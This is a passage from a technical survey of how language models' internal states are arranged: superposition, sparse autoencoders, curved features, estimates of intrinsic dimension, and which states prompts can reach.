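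Whether a linear readout succeeds can depend on which property is chosen. In a small network trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear readouts distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy. Frequency in the training text also seems to matter. The survey reports that in two language models a linear map matched countries to their capitals, but none matched companies to their chief executives, a pairing that appears less often. As with linear maps between models, a perfect result proves little when there are fewer texts than dimensions. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) left out two subjects for this reason.

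Perpendicular directions are also weak evidence, because directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Park and colleagues found that most pairs of their concepts were nearly perpendicular, but the LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't.

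### Why thousands of dimensions leave so much room

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In three dimensions, only three lines can be mutually perpendicular, and any four lines include a pair with a cosine of at least 1/3, ignoring the sign. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 mutually perpendicular lines, and for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

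To see why, build each direction by tossing a coin for every coordinate and writing 1/64 for heads and −1/64 for tails. The cosine between two such directions is the average of 4,096 numbers, each of which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. They mostly cancel, so the average typically lies about 1/√4096 = 1/64, or 0.016, from zero. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound on larger deviations:

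P(|cos| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2)

For t = 0.1, this is less than three in a billion. A set of m directions has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that reach the limit is below m² exp(−dt²/2). If this bound is at most 1, at least one set of m directions has no such pair. This guarantees exp(dt²/4) directions, or about 28,000 with all cosines under 0.1. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 quadruples the exponent and raises the guaranteed number to about 6 × 10¹⁷. Doubling the width d at a fixed tolerance doubles the exponent, which squares the guaranteed number.

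| Cosines under | Smallest angle | Directions, from counting pairs | Directions, discarding bad candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 13 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 28,000 | 390 million |
| 0.15 | 81.4° | 10 billion | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁵ |

These figures are guaranteed minimums. The first row is too low, because 4,096 perpendicular directions always exist. The last column comes from a better method, which places directions one at a time and discards any candidate too close to an earlier one. The earlier directions can't rule out every candidate until there are about ½ exp(dt²/2) of them. *LLMs and Beyond* gives more than 10²⁰ directions for a cosine of 0.15, which this method yields if only positive cosines count as too close.

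Changing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the simpler count by a factor of about 20 trillion. An estimate of how many concepts a latent space can hold therefore means little without a stated tolerance. The tolerance depends on what the later layers do with a state.

### Superposition in a small network

Geometry alone doesn't show that training makes use of this room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can. Their networks compressed a list of features into a state with fewer dimensions and then rebuilt the list from the state. With s for the list of feature strengths, the computation is:

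x = Ws, rebuilt s = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the artificial training data, each feature was either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The fixed probability that a feature was zero is called its sparsity. Training reduced the squared difference between the original and rebuilt lists, with more weight on features the researchers labelled important.

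In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

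The pentagon can be worked through by hand. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU turn all but the first into zero. (Feature 1 itself comes out at 0.69, which longer vectors could correct.)

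Suppose that features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1. Their sum has length 0.62 and points exactly along feature 2, which lies between them. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same state, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. If each feature is active half the time, at least two of the five are active together in 81 percent of inputs. If each is active a tenth of the time, this happens in only 8 percent of inputs, few enough that errors on them do little harm to the network's overall performance.

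The same trade-off appears in the formula for the error. For a network without the ReLU, and with Iᵢ for the importance of feature i and eᵢ for its direction, the error behaves like:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |eᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (eᵢ·eⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU makes negative overlap harmless when only one feature is active, so superposition is useful for rare features. Elhage and colleagues also found sharp transitions between leaving a feature out, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) repeats the set-up with equally important features and describes a similar sequence, from perpendicular storage through partial superposition to storing every feature.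 In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far their findings applied to real networks.

### How many features can be active at once

Suppose all cosines between feature directions are under μ, and k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1. Garg and colleagues add up the overlaps to show that a linear readout of any one feature then has an error below kμ. At width 4,096, the number of directions guaranteed to keep this error under 0.5 falls quickly as more features become active. With four active features, the cosines must stay under 0.125, and counting pairs guarantees nearly nine million directions. With five, the limit is 0.1 and the guarantee is 28,000. With ten, the limit is 0.05, and counting pairs guarantees no more than the 4,096 perpendicular directions that already fit.

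This is the worst case, in which all the overlaps have the same sign. Usually they partly cancel. With random directions and k features active at full strength, a typical error is √(k/d), or 0.16 for 100 active features. But in a dictionary of a million features, some errors will be unusually large, and the largest would be about 0.8, enough to make an absent feature look almost fully present.

Garg and colleagues' main theorem covers readouts that must work for every combination of k active features out of m. If the readout is linear, the width has to grow roughly as k² log m. If the readout can search for the shortest explanation of a state, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) draws a corresponding distinction between linear superposition, which a linear decoder can undo, and non-linear superposition, which it can't. The linear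 requirement is the relevant one for a neuron in the next layer, because a neuron starts with a dot product. Garg and colleagues find that adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't reduce the required width much.

The number of features a model can use also depends heavily on the details of the next layer. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) applies several criteria of success to layers that recover features or compute with them. It finds that, in the limit of very wide layers, the natural logarithm of the number of features can reach d/(2ck), where the constant c depends on the criterion and the bias. For a layer that detects whether several features are present together, setting the bias at the midpoint raises c from 1 to 4, which reduces the permitted number of features to its fourth root. If we apply the formula to a width d of 4,096 with k = 100 active features, the permitted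 number drops from about 780 million to about 170.

The directions of features can be close together, as long as the readout vector of each feature is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others. In a plane, let "cat" have the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (1, 1), only 45 degrees apart. The readout vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" recover both strengths exactly. Garg and colleagues prove that very large sets of features can work this way, unless all the vectors must have a length close to 1. The dot products between readouts and directions also stay the same when we stretch the space as described earlier, so they measure interference better than the cosines between directions.

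A model needs more width to compute with features in superposition than to store them. The number of features it can store grows exponentially with the width, d. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews constructions that simulate circuits about d^1.5 features wide, and others that come close to d² by applying a threshold after every stage. For a width of 4,096, that is about 260,000 and 17 million features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

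If a layer has a million features and 50 of them are active, there are about 3 × 10²³⁵ possible mixtures, even before we count differences in strength.

### What sparse autoencoders count

In a real language model, nobody knows the feature directions in advance. The usual method of looking for them is dictionary learning with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the language model's states. In the notation used here, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives its form as:

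s = σ(W₁x + b₁), rebuilt x = W₂s + b₂

The list s is much longer than the state x, and σ sets most of the entries in s to zero. Each column of W₂ is a candidate feature direction. Training reduces the squared difference between x and its rebuilt version, usually with a penalty on the number or size of the nonzero entries. Instead of using a penalty, some versions keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

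According to *LLMs and Beyond*, SAEs break a state down into dozens of components, each drawn from a vocabulary of millions of learned concepts. Researchers choose the size of this vocabulary, which is the length of s, before training starts, so an SAE with four million entries is not enough evidence that the language model has four million features.

Some evidence does support individual entries. Lee and colleagues recount how Anthropic researchers found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When the researchers increased its strength, the model's text shifted towards the bridge. This one intervention shows that changing the state along that entry's direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that the model's own computation divides its states into the same units as the SAE.

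Splitting is one reason for doubt. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as several narrower entries in a larger SAE replacing one broad entry in a small one. A single entry for dogs might become separate entries for puppies, working dogs and dogs in fiction. Counting entries would then give three features instead of one, even though the language model had not changed.

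In a related problem called absorption, an entry for animals may stay inactive on texts about dogs, because the dog entry already covers them and activating both would increase the penalty. The animal entry then has an exception for dogs that may not correspond to anything in the language model. *C²R* (2026) traces both splitting and absorption to training objectives that measure the sparsity of each state separately, regardless of whether similar states use the same entries. It adds a term that rewards this consistency and reports much less splitting and absorption, without making the SAE worse at rebuilding states. If a different training objective can change the features that much, part of the original count must come from the method.

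The preference for short explanations can also select the wrong one. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together produce the same state as feature 2 alone. Even if an SAE had all five directions, it would tend to use feature 2 when features 1 and 3 were the active ones, because one active entry has a lower sparsity penalty than two. This is an extreme case in only two dimensions, but a state has infinitely many decompositions whenever there are more directions than dimensions, and sparsity doesn't always identify the right one.

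A more direct test is to train an SAE again on the same states with a different random start. If SAEs found the language model's own units, the new run should find them again. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports in its title that individual features don't reliably return, but the subspaces they span do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Researchers also haven't settled when entries from two SAEs count as the same feature, which is the subject of *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026). A stable subspace with unstable directions suggests that SAEs detect something real in the language model but that the boundaries between features are partly arbitrary.

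An SAE also doesn't explain the difference between each state and its rebuilt version. Garg and colleagues describe SAE features as capturing much of the original information. The unexplained part could contain rare features, curved features that no single direction can represent, or just noise, and the count of dictionary entries includes none of these. The true number of features could therefore be higher or lower than the size of any dictionary, and there may be no exact number.

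### Room for a pattern

Geometrically, a latent space can be described as the structure of all the patterns a model could form. The space of Llama 3.1 8B has room for 6 × 10¹⁷ nearly perpendicular directions. This number depends only on the width of the space and how close to perpendicular the directions must be. It was the same before training, when the weights were random, so it doesn't measure what the model has learned.

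The weights set a much lower limit. Eight billion parameters of 16 bits each contain about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. Giving each of the 6 × 10¹⁷ directions an independent meaning would require nearly five million times as many, even at one bit per direction. A compact rule could give meaning to a huge family of directions, as ten digits and the rules of place value give meaning to every numeral. The model would then have learned the rule and its components rather than each pattern separately.

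Some mixtures of learned features may be impossible to produce with any prompt. Texts need to be about 47 tokens long before they outnumber the 3 × 10²³⁵ mixtures of 50 features, and even then, counting can't show that some text produces each mixture. Many mixtures may combine features that never occur together at the same word, such as those for a French recipe and a Japanese tax form.

Ordinary text may also use only a small part of the space. Saglam and colleagues studied 11 language models and found that under 10 percent of the dimensions often account for nearly all the variation between the states of scientific abstracts, though they add that the other dimensions may contain finer detail. If features had to fit into 410 dimensions instead of 4,096, counting pairs at a tolerance of 0.2 would guarantee only 60 directions, fewer than the 410 perpendicular directions that a space of that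 size always has.

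## Which parts of the space text occupies

The occupied set is the part of a latent space where the states of real texts lie. A count of nearly perpendicular directions measures how much room the space has, but does not locate this set. An exact definition must specify a layer, which texts count as ordinary, and a distance. A state belongs to the occupied set if it lies within that distance of the state of some ordinary text at that layer. The definition needs a distance because a finite collection of texts gives only separate points, which have no volume.

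Prompts can also be gibberish, so a state that a prompt can reach may lie outside the occupied set. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran passages of Thoreau's *Walden* and strings of random tokens through GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters and a width of 1,024. Both kinds of text followed similar paths through the layers, but at every layer a flat boundary separated the prose from the gibberish.

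### Four kinds of region

Researchers use "region" for at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The simplest region is the set of all states x for which w·x exceeds b, where w is a fixed vector and b a fixed number. Saglam and colleagues looked for boundaries of this kind between scientific subjects, using roughly 4,000 to 20,000 abstracts per subject. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a perfect boundary existed for all 15 pairs of six subjects. In the smallest GPT-2, none existed, although the best boundaries still put 97 percent of abstracts on the correct side. Width alone explains part of this difference. If points were assigned to two groups at random, a perfect boundary would exist half the time for about 8,200 points in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, but for only about 1,540 points in GPT-2's 768. Perfect separation in Llama is therefore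 strong evidence that two subjects occupy different regions when each has 20,000 abstracts, but weak evidence when each has only about 4,000.

A linear subspace contains all weighted sums of a few fixed vectors, such as a plane through the origin of a three-dimensional space. Researchers usually look for one with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then repeats the search among the directions perpendicular to those already found. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used PCA to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku processes text with a fixed line width, where predicting a line break requires a count of the characters since the last one. They averaged the model's states for each count from 1 to 150, and six principal components accounted for 95 percent of the variance among the averages.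 They then deleted the leading components from the states at one early layer. Compared with deleting a random subspace of the same size, this seriously damaged the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

Within those six dimensions, the averages follow a single twisting curve as the count rises. Such a curve is an example of a manifold, a set that looks flat up close but can bend over longer distances. To test the curve, the researchers took a line that had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average state for 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this in the six dimensions alone was enough to change where the model broke the line.

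Finally, a region can be a cell, a set of states from which the remaining layers produce nearly the same output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) compared the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continued with "quiet", and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", which it continued with "a". They moved the last token's state in a straight line from its value in the first prompt to its value in the second. The output barely changed at first, jumped partway along, and then barely changed again, so the two states lay in different cells. Because the behavior of the later layers defines a cell, most of the states in it may be ones that no text produces.

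### How much of the space text fills

States of text have nearly the same length at a given layer. In a LessWrong post about a 2026 preprint, Guda reports this for all the models tested and describes the states as lying in a thin shell around the origin. This is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just beneath its surface. At a width of 4,096, the outer 1 percent of the radius contains all but about a billionth of a billionth of the volume, so points scattered at random through the ball would also form a thin shell. The state at the first position is a known exception. ICLR Blogposts show that in GPT-2 and an early LLaMA model it is far longer than the rest, even when the first token isn't the special start token.

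Text covers the directions of the states unevenly. Sarfati and colleagues found that the *Walden* passages formed a tight bundle around a common average path. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, took six two-dimensional slices of OLMo 3 7B's latent space, each through the states of three random tokens. The areas around these states were packed together in one hemisphere. A hemisphere still contains half of all directions, and six slices can't show how much of that half text fills.

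Saglam and colleagues used PCA to get the previous section's figure of under 10 percent of the dimensions. They took each state just before the model generated its first word, in 128 layers altogether, and counted the components needed to account for 90 percent of the variance. The remaining components all had some variance too, so the abstracts' states varied in every direction, but only slightly in most.

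A direction with little variation may still matter to the output. Guda found that the unembedding direction of the predicted token lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically lie about 89 degrees from any given axis, so the prediction direction is slightly closer to the main axes than chance, though still nearly perpendicular. This makes the result less striking than Guda suggests. Still, a study that kept only the main axes could discard much of what selects the next word.

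Sarfati and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the output. They cut *Walden* into passages of 50 tokens, used about 3,000 to 14,000 of them, and followed the state of each passage's last token through GPT-2's 24 layers. After every layer, they kept only the K leading components of the state. They compared the final next-token probabilities with the originals using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With K = 256, the divergence was about a tenth of that between unrelated passages, so a quarter of the dimensions preserved most of the prediction.

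The passages still use the other 768 dimensions, however, because the leading directions rotate a little from layer to layer. By the last layer, describing even the first few of these directions takes all the original axes. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the passages follow a curved surface of about 256 dimensions that winds through the full space. That number depends on how much error one accepts, because the divergence fell gradually and had not reached zero at 256.

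They also approximated the paths with a simple rule. It predicts the state τ layers after layer t:

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w

Here R(t)ᵀ expresses the state in the principal axes of layer t, Λ stretches each coordinate, and R(t + τ) converts the result back using the axes of the later layer. The term w is Gaussian noise, independent in every coordinate, with a variance of 0.64 × exp(0.18(t + τ)), which grows by about 20 percent per layer. Clouds of simulated states closely resembled clouds of real ones.

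The paper describes this as a model with few parameters. That is true of the noise, which has two, but each rotation in a 1,024-dimensional space takes about half a million numbers, which come from the data. The rule also describes the cloud better than it describes any single text. GPT-2's path for a given passage is deterministic, so w stands for everything specific to the passage that the average stretch and rotation miss.

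Two controls show that the bundle depends on training. In GPT-2 with random weights, the states moved along nearly straight, parallel paths, and the noise formula failed. With only layers 13 to 24 randomised, the states stopped progressing at layer 12 and diffused around their positions there.

### Curved features

A subspace only bounds where states lie. In the weekday circles mentioned earlier, the days take up two dimensions but lie only on the circle. Engels and colleagues described such circles for weekdays and months in 2024, and Saglam and colleagues cite the weekday result. A straight line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends although they are neighbours. On a circle, the seven days sit about 51 degrees apart, and "two days later" is the same rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day. Adding a fixed vector cannot do this, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points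 in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. A weaker linear account still holds, since two linear readouts recover a day's position on the circle, but no single feature direction represents the day of the week.

The line-length study is a stronger warning, because the usual linear test succeeds. After the first layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear readout of the character count reaches an R² of 0.985, so it accounts for 98.5 percent of the variation. The model could still store the count along a curve. Each step of a spiral staircase is higher than the last, so a readout of height would work perfectly without revealing the turns.

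The bends make it easier to tell counts apart. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features for the count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Each feature is roughly a direction with a threshold. On a straight line, a threshold can select only the counts above or below some value, but on a curve it can select a range in the middle. Suppose counts from 0 to 150 run along a half-circle of radius 1, so that each character is 1.2 degrees. A feature pointing at count 50 with a threshold of 0.97 is active only from 39 to 61.

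Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular dimension would separate them even better but would use 150 dimensions. The twisting curve is a compromise, and Gurnee and colleagues show with a small mathematical model that it produces ripples, in which a readout for one count responds strongly to close neighbours, negatively to counts further off, and weakly positively to some beyond those. Certain attention heads use the curve's shape by rotating the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a fixed offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The dot product is then large when a certain number of characters remain in the line.

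The ten features rebuild the curve closely, with small kinks, and the paper treats the features and the curve as equally valid descriptions of the same object. But the features aren't separate units, because neighbouring ones share one underlying quantity. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* follows the same procedure on open models and also finds features with hill-shaped responses to position. It adds that automatically generated labels for these features often miss their role in counting.

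The evidence on emotions is weaker. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B processes short stories. After each sentence, the researchers asked the model to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for surprise, disgust, anger, happiness, sadness and fear. Separately, without asking for ratings, they recorded the model's state at the last token of each sentence and fitted a surface to these states. As a story's mood changes, its states trace a path over the surface. The arrangement of the six emotions resembles a standard model from psychology that places emotions by how pleasant and how energetic they are.

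Goodfire describes the surface as curved but does not measure its curvature, and it plots the emotions with a method that can make flat data look curved. A flat plane with pleasantness and energy as its axes would explain the resemblance to the psychological model equally well. The result supports an ordered space of emotions, but whether a linear account is enough remains open until someone compares the curved and flat shapes on new stories.

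### Estimating the number of dimensions

The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even when crumpled, and the character-count curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, even though it twists through six dimensions. PCA would give six for the curve because it counts the straight directions along which the curve varies.

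Most estimates for language models use distances between neighbours instead. A common one, TwoNN, needs only the distance r₁ from each point to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest. Suppose the points lie evenly in a small k-dimensional ball. The volume of such a ball is proportional to its radius to the power k, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within half of r₂ is (1/2)ᵏ. On a line, r₂ is at least twice r₁ for half of all points, on a surface for a quarter, and in ten dimensions for about one in a thousand. With μ for the ratio r₂/r₁ and n for the number of points, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting estimate as:

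k = n / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μₙ)

An average logarithm of 0.1 therefore means ten dimensions. No layer's states exactly satisfy the assumption of even spacing, and other methods make different compromises. Some use more neighbours and estimate the dimension separately around each point, so the estimates must then be combined. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes a correction that averages the inverses of the estimates and then inverts the result. If the estimate is 5 for half the points and 20 for the other half, the ordinary average is 12.5 and the corrected one is 8.

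The estimated dimension also depends on scale. Up close, small irregularities can make a thread look three-dimensional. From further away it looks like a line, and from further still, a tightly wound ball of it looks three-dimensional again. For this reason, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which uses an estimator called GRIDE, says researchers need to compute the dimension at several neighbourhood sizes.

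Sample size also limits estimates of dimensionality. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) examines Llama 3 states for 483 sentences in each of many languages and shows how the estimate depends on the fraction of sentences used. A tenth of the sentences gives about 48 points, which can't span more than about 48 dimensions in any model. The general pattern across layers remains with the smaller sample, but some finer features disappear unless the estimate is corrected.

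That profile usually peaks in the middle layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports this peak in intrinsic dimension in all six models it tested. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) summarises earlier work with the same pattern, which some researchers interpret as a phase in which the model combines abstract information about the text before narrowing it down to a prediction. But Saglam and colleagues, who counted principal components, found that states were most compressed in the middle layers of Llama models and in the early layers of Mistral 24B and Gemma 2B. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a curved surface can rise while the number of straight directions the surface extends along falls. The studies also used different texts.

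A low measured dimension partly reflects the choice of texts, which can matter more than the choice of model. Guda used an effective dimension, defined as the square of the summed variances along all principal axes divided by the sum of the squared variances. With the prediction direction removed, the leading part of the variation had about 4 effective dimensions for 224 short questions and 13.6 for 96 open-ended writing prompts. Rewording the questions or adding clutter hardly changed the result, but adding different questions did. This is unsurprising because the 224 questions were variants of only 14 items, and the averages of 14 groups can span at most 13 dimensions. Across 18 models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192, the effective dimension of the leading part showed no clear growth with width.

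Some researchers also dispute that there is a smooth surface to measure. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests the vectors in the embedding table, one token at a time. On a smooth k-dimensional surface, the volume within a small distance r of any point should grow as r to the power k. The paper finds tokens in each of four language models whose surroundings don't fit a gently curved surface. A single dimension for the whole table averages over areas near these tokens where the dimension changes or isn't well defined. The test covers only the input vectors, so it doesn't rule out smooth surfaces in later layers, such as the character-count curve.

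### What flat pictures can show

Most published pictures of latent spaces are two-dimensional, so they depend on how the software reduces the number of dimensions. In ICLR Blogposts, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo used PCA and UMAP to make such pictures from GPT-2 and LLaMA states for passages from old books. PCA projects the points onto the plane of their two leading components. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that linked points stay close together.

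A PCA picture is a projection, so it can bring points closer together but never push them apart. Groups of states that are far apart in the picture are at least that far apart in the latent space, but groups that overlap may still be well separated in one of the 4,094 dimensions the picture omits. An empty area means that no state in the sample has that combination of the two leading coordinates. Distances and empty areas in a UMAP picture don't have these meanings. The software and its settings determine how much white space appears between groups, so a blank patch does not represent an unused part of the latent space.

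Ning and colleagues found that attention outputs and MLP outputs form separate groups in the intermediate layers, a pattern they had not seen in earlier work. They also found that GPT-2's position vectors form a helix. Both observations required careful preparation, because the very long states at the first position dominate a PCA plot and squeeze everything else together. The researchers could leave these states out or scale all states to the same length. They also plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components to look for structure beyond the first two. Such choices can reveal a pattern, but they also give researchers many chances to find one, so the plots are better treated as a source of hypotheses. Saglam and colleagues left out such plots because the standard techniques often distort high-dimensional geometry.

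Fernando and Guitchounts laid a grid, typically ten by ten, over the two leading components of Llama 3.1 8B's states, converted each grid point back into a full state and inserted it into the model. They report that states followed curved, self-correcting paths, with something like a pull towards certain positions in the lower layers. Because the conversion sets every other component to its average, the inserted states lacked nearly all the detail of a real text.

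### Moving a state off the occupied set

If unoccupied states led to strange outputs, a small push away from the states of text should have an immediate effect. In most of the models tested so far, it doesn't. Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair, they replaced the last state after the first layer with

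x(α) = x_A + α(x_B − x_A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final state moved from that of prompt A. The typical curve was flat, then steep, then flat again. The steep part was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Crossing one boundary between cells could switch the sign of the inner detector in hundreds or thousands of MLP neurons, so cells are much larger than the pieces into which individual neurons divide the space.

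When two prompts had nearly the same meaning, the output instead changed steadily from one to the other, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as movement within a single cell. They saw similar cells in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but Gemma was an exception.

A straight line between two states passes through shorter vectors, which might cause some of the effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore rotated states and kept their length constant. With e for a direction perpendicular to the state x, the rotated state is:

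x(α) = cos(α) x + sin(α) |x| e

They rotated the last state of each of 30 five-token prompts, usually after layer 2, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations again had little effect, this time in six models including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then recorded the angle at which the change crossed a threshold, using differences between paired prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" as feature directions. If only the size of the rotation mattered, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions would cross the threshold at the same angle as either alone. Mixtures of feature directions needed a larger angle, but mixtures of random directions did not.

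The size of this effect follows from their formula, in which an exponent p equals 2 when no direction is special. They measured a p of about 2.3 for the feature directions. For two equally effective directions, the sine of the angle must then be larger by a factor of 2 to the power (1/2 − 1/p), an increase of about 5 percent. This fits the theory that models suppress interference between features in superposition while letting real features through, but the effect is small.

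*Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that each successive layer of GPT-2 Large made the flat stretches flatter and the boundary sharper. Holding the MLP outputs constant during the interpolation made the flat stretches disappear, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without normalisation gave almost the same curves.

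Artificial states have less of this protection. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built states by combining entries from a sparse autoencoder. Real states had flatter surroundings than these mixtures, so adding plausible features together isn't enough to produce a state that behaves like one from text. Many of the mixtures counted in the previous section may therefore lie outside the occupied set.

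Finlayson and colleagues tested a closer imitation by generating random states with the same average, variances and correlations as the states of text, so PCA would assign both sets the same number of dimensions. They then measured how much each state's length changed over a few layers. Real states usually grew moderately, while the imitations tended to shrink in many layers. At the layer that best separated the two in Llama 3.1 8B, a random real state had a more typical growth value than a random imitation 98 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for Qwen 3 8B and nearly 100 percent for OLMo 3 7B. The states of text therefore have structure that counting principal components cannot detect.

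As the imitations passed through further layers, their growth approached that of real states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers pull unusual states back towards the occupied set. They describe that set as a cluster of basins, where nearby states move closer together through the layers, with barriers of stretched space between the basins. If they are right, many unoccupied states lead to the same outputs as occupied ones, so a model can miss a vast number of exact points without missing any distinct behaviour.

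The basins also correspond to recognisable properties of text. In slices through Llama states from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles, each language had its own basin, and the English one was the largest. To test whether basins affect the output, Finlayson and colleagues pushed English states towards Chinese in two ways. The first used the same push for every state, with a strength tuned in advance. The second adjusted the strength so that each state landed at the bottom of a neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of web text from outside Wikipedia, the most likely next token was Chinese 74.8 percent of the time with the fixed push and 77.9 percent with the adjusted one. The improvement is some evidence that the basins affect the output, but it is small, and the fixed push already worked for most states without using any information about the basins.

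## Which internal states a prompt can produce

Finlayson and colleagues used activation steering to push from English towards Chinese. If some prompt produces the same state as a steering vector, steering is a shortcut to a result a user could get with words. If no prompt does, the model's behaviour under steering may be a poor guide to its behaviour on text.

A short counting argument shows that almost no state has a prompt. The argument is correct, but it proves less than it appears to.

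### The counting argument

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the set of all prompts is countable, meaning that they can be put in one list, with the one-token prompts first, then the two-token prompts, and so on. With the weights fixed, each prompt produces exactly one state at its last token after a given layer, so the prompt-reachable states at that layer are countable too. (The last token is enough, because the state at any earlier token is also the last state of a shorter prompt.) The latent space ℝᵈ is a continuum, and a countable set of points in it has zero volume. If the first point on the list is enclosed in a ball of volume ε/2, the second in a ball of volume ε/4, the third in a ball of volume ε/8, and so on, the balls have a combined volume of at most ε, and ε can be as small as one likes.

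If a state is drawn at random from any continuous distribution, the probability that some prompt produces it is therefore zero. The same would be true of a table that assigned a random vector to every text, so the result doesn't depend on attention or training.

The argument also doesn't establish how large the holes are. Fractions, for example, are countable, yet every real number has a fraction within a billionth of it. Researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own states rather than choosing them at random, so adding one to a prompt's state might produce exactly the state of another prompt. Ruling this out requires a theorem about transformers.

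### Different prompts, different states

The theorem about steering builds on an earlier one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the map from prompts to last-token states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different states. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of the model's weights before training.

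In the toy model with two tokens, w is the entry in W that took the values 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The state of A is (1, w) and the state of B is (1, 1), so the squared distance between them is (1 − w)². This is zero only when w = 1, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being exactly 1.

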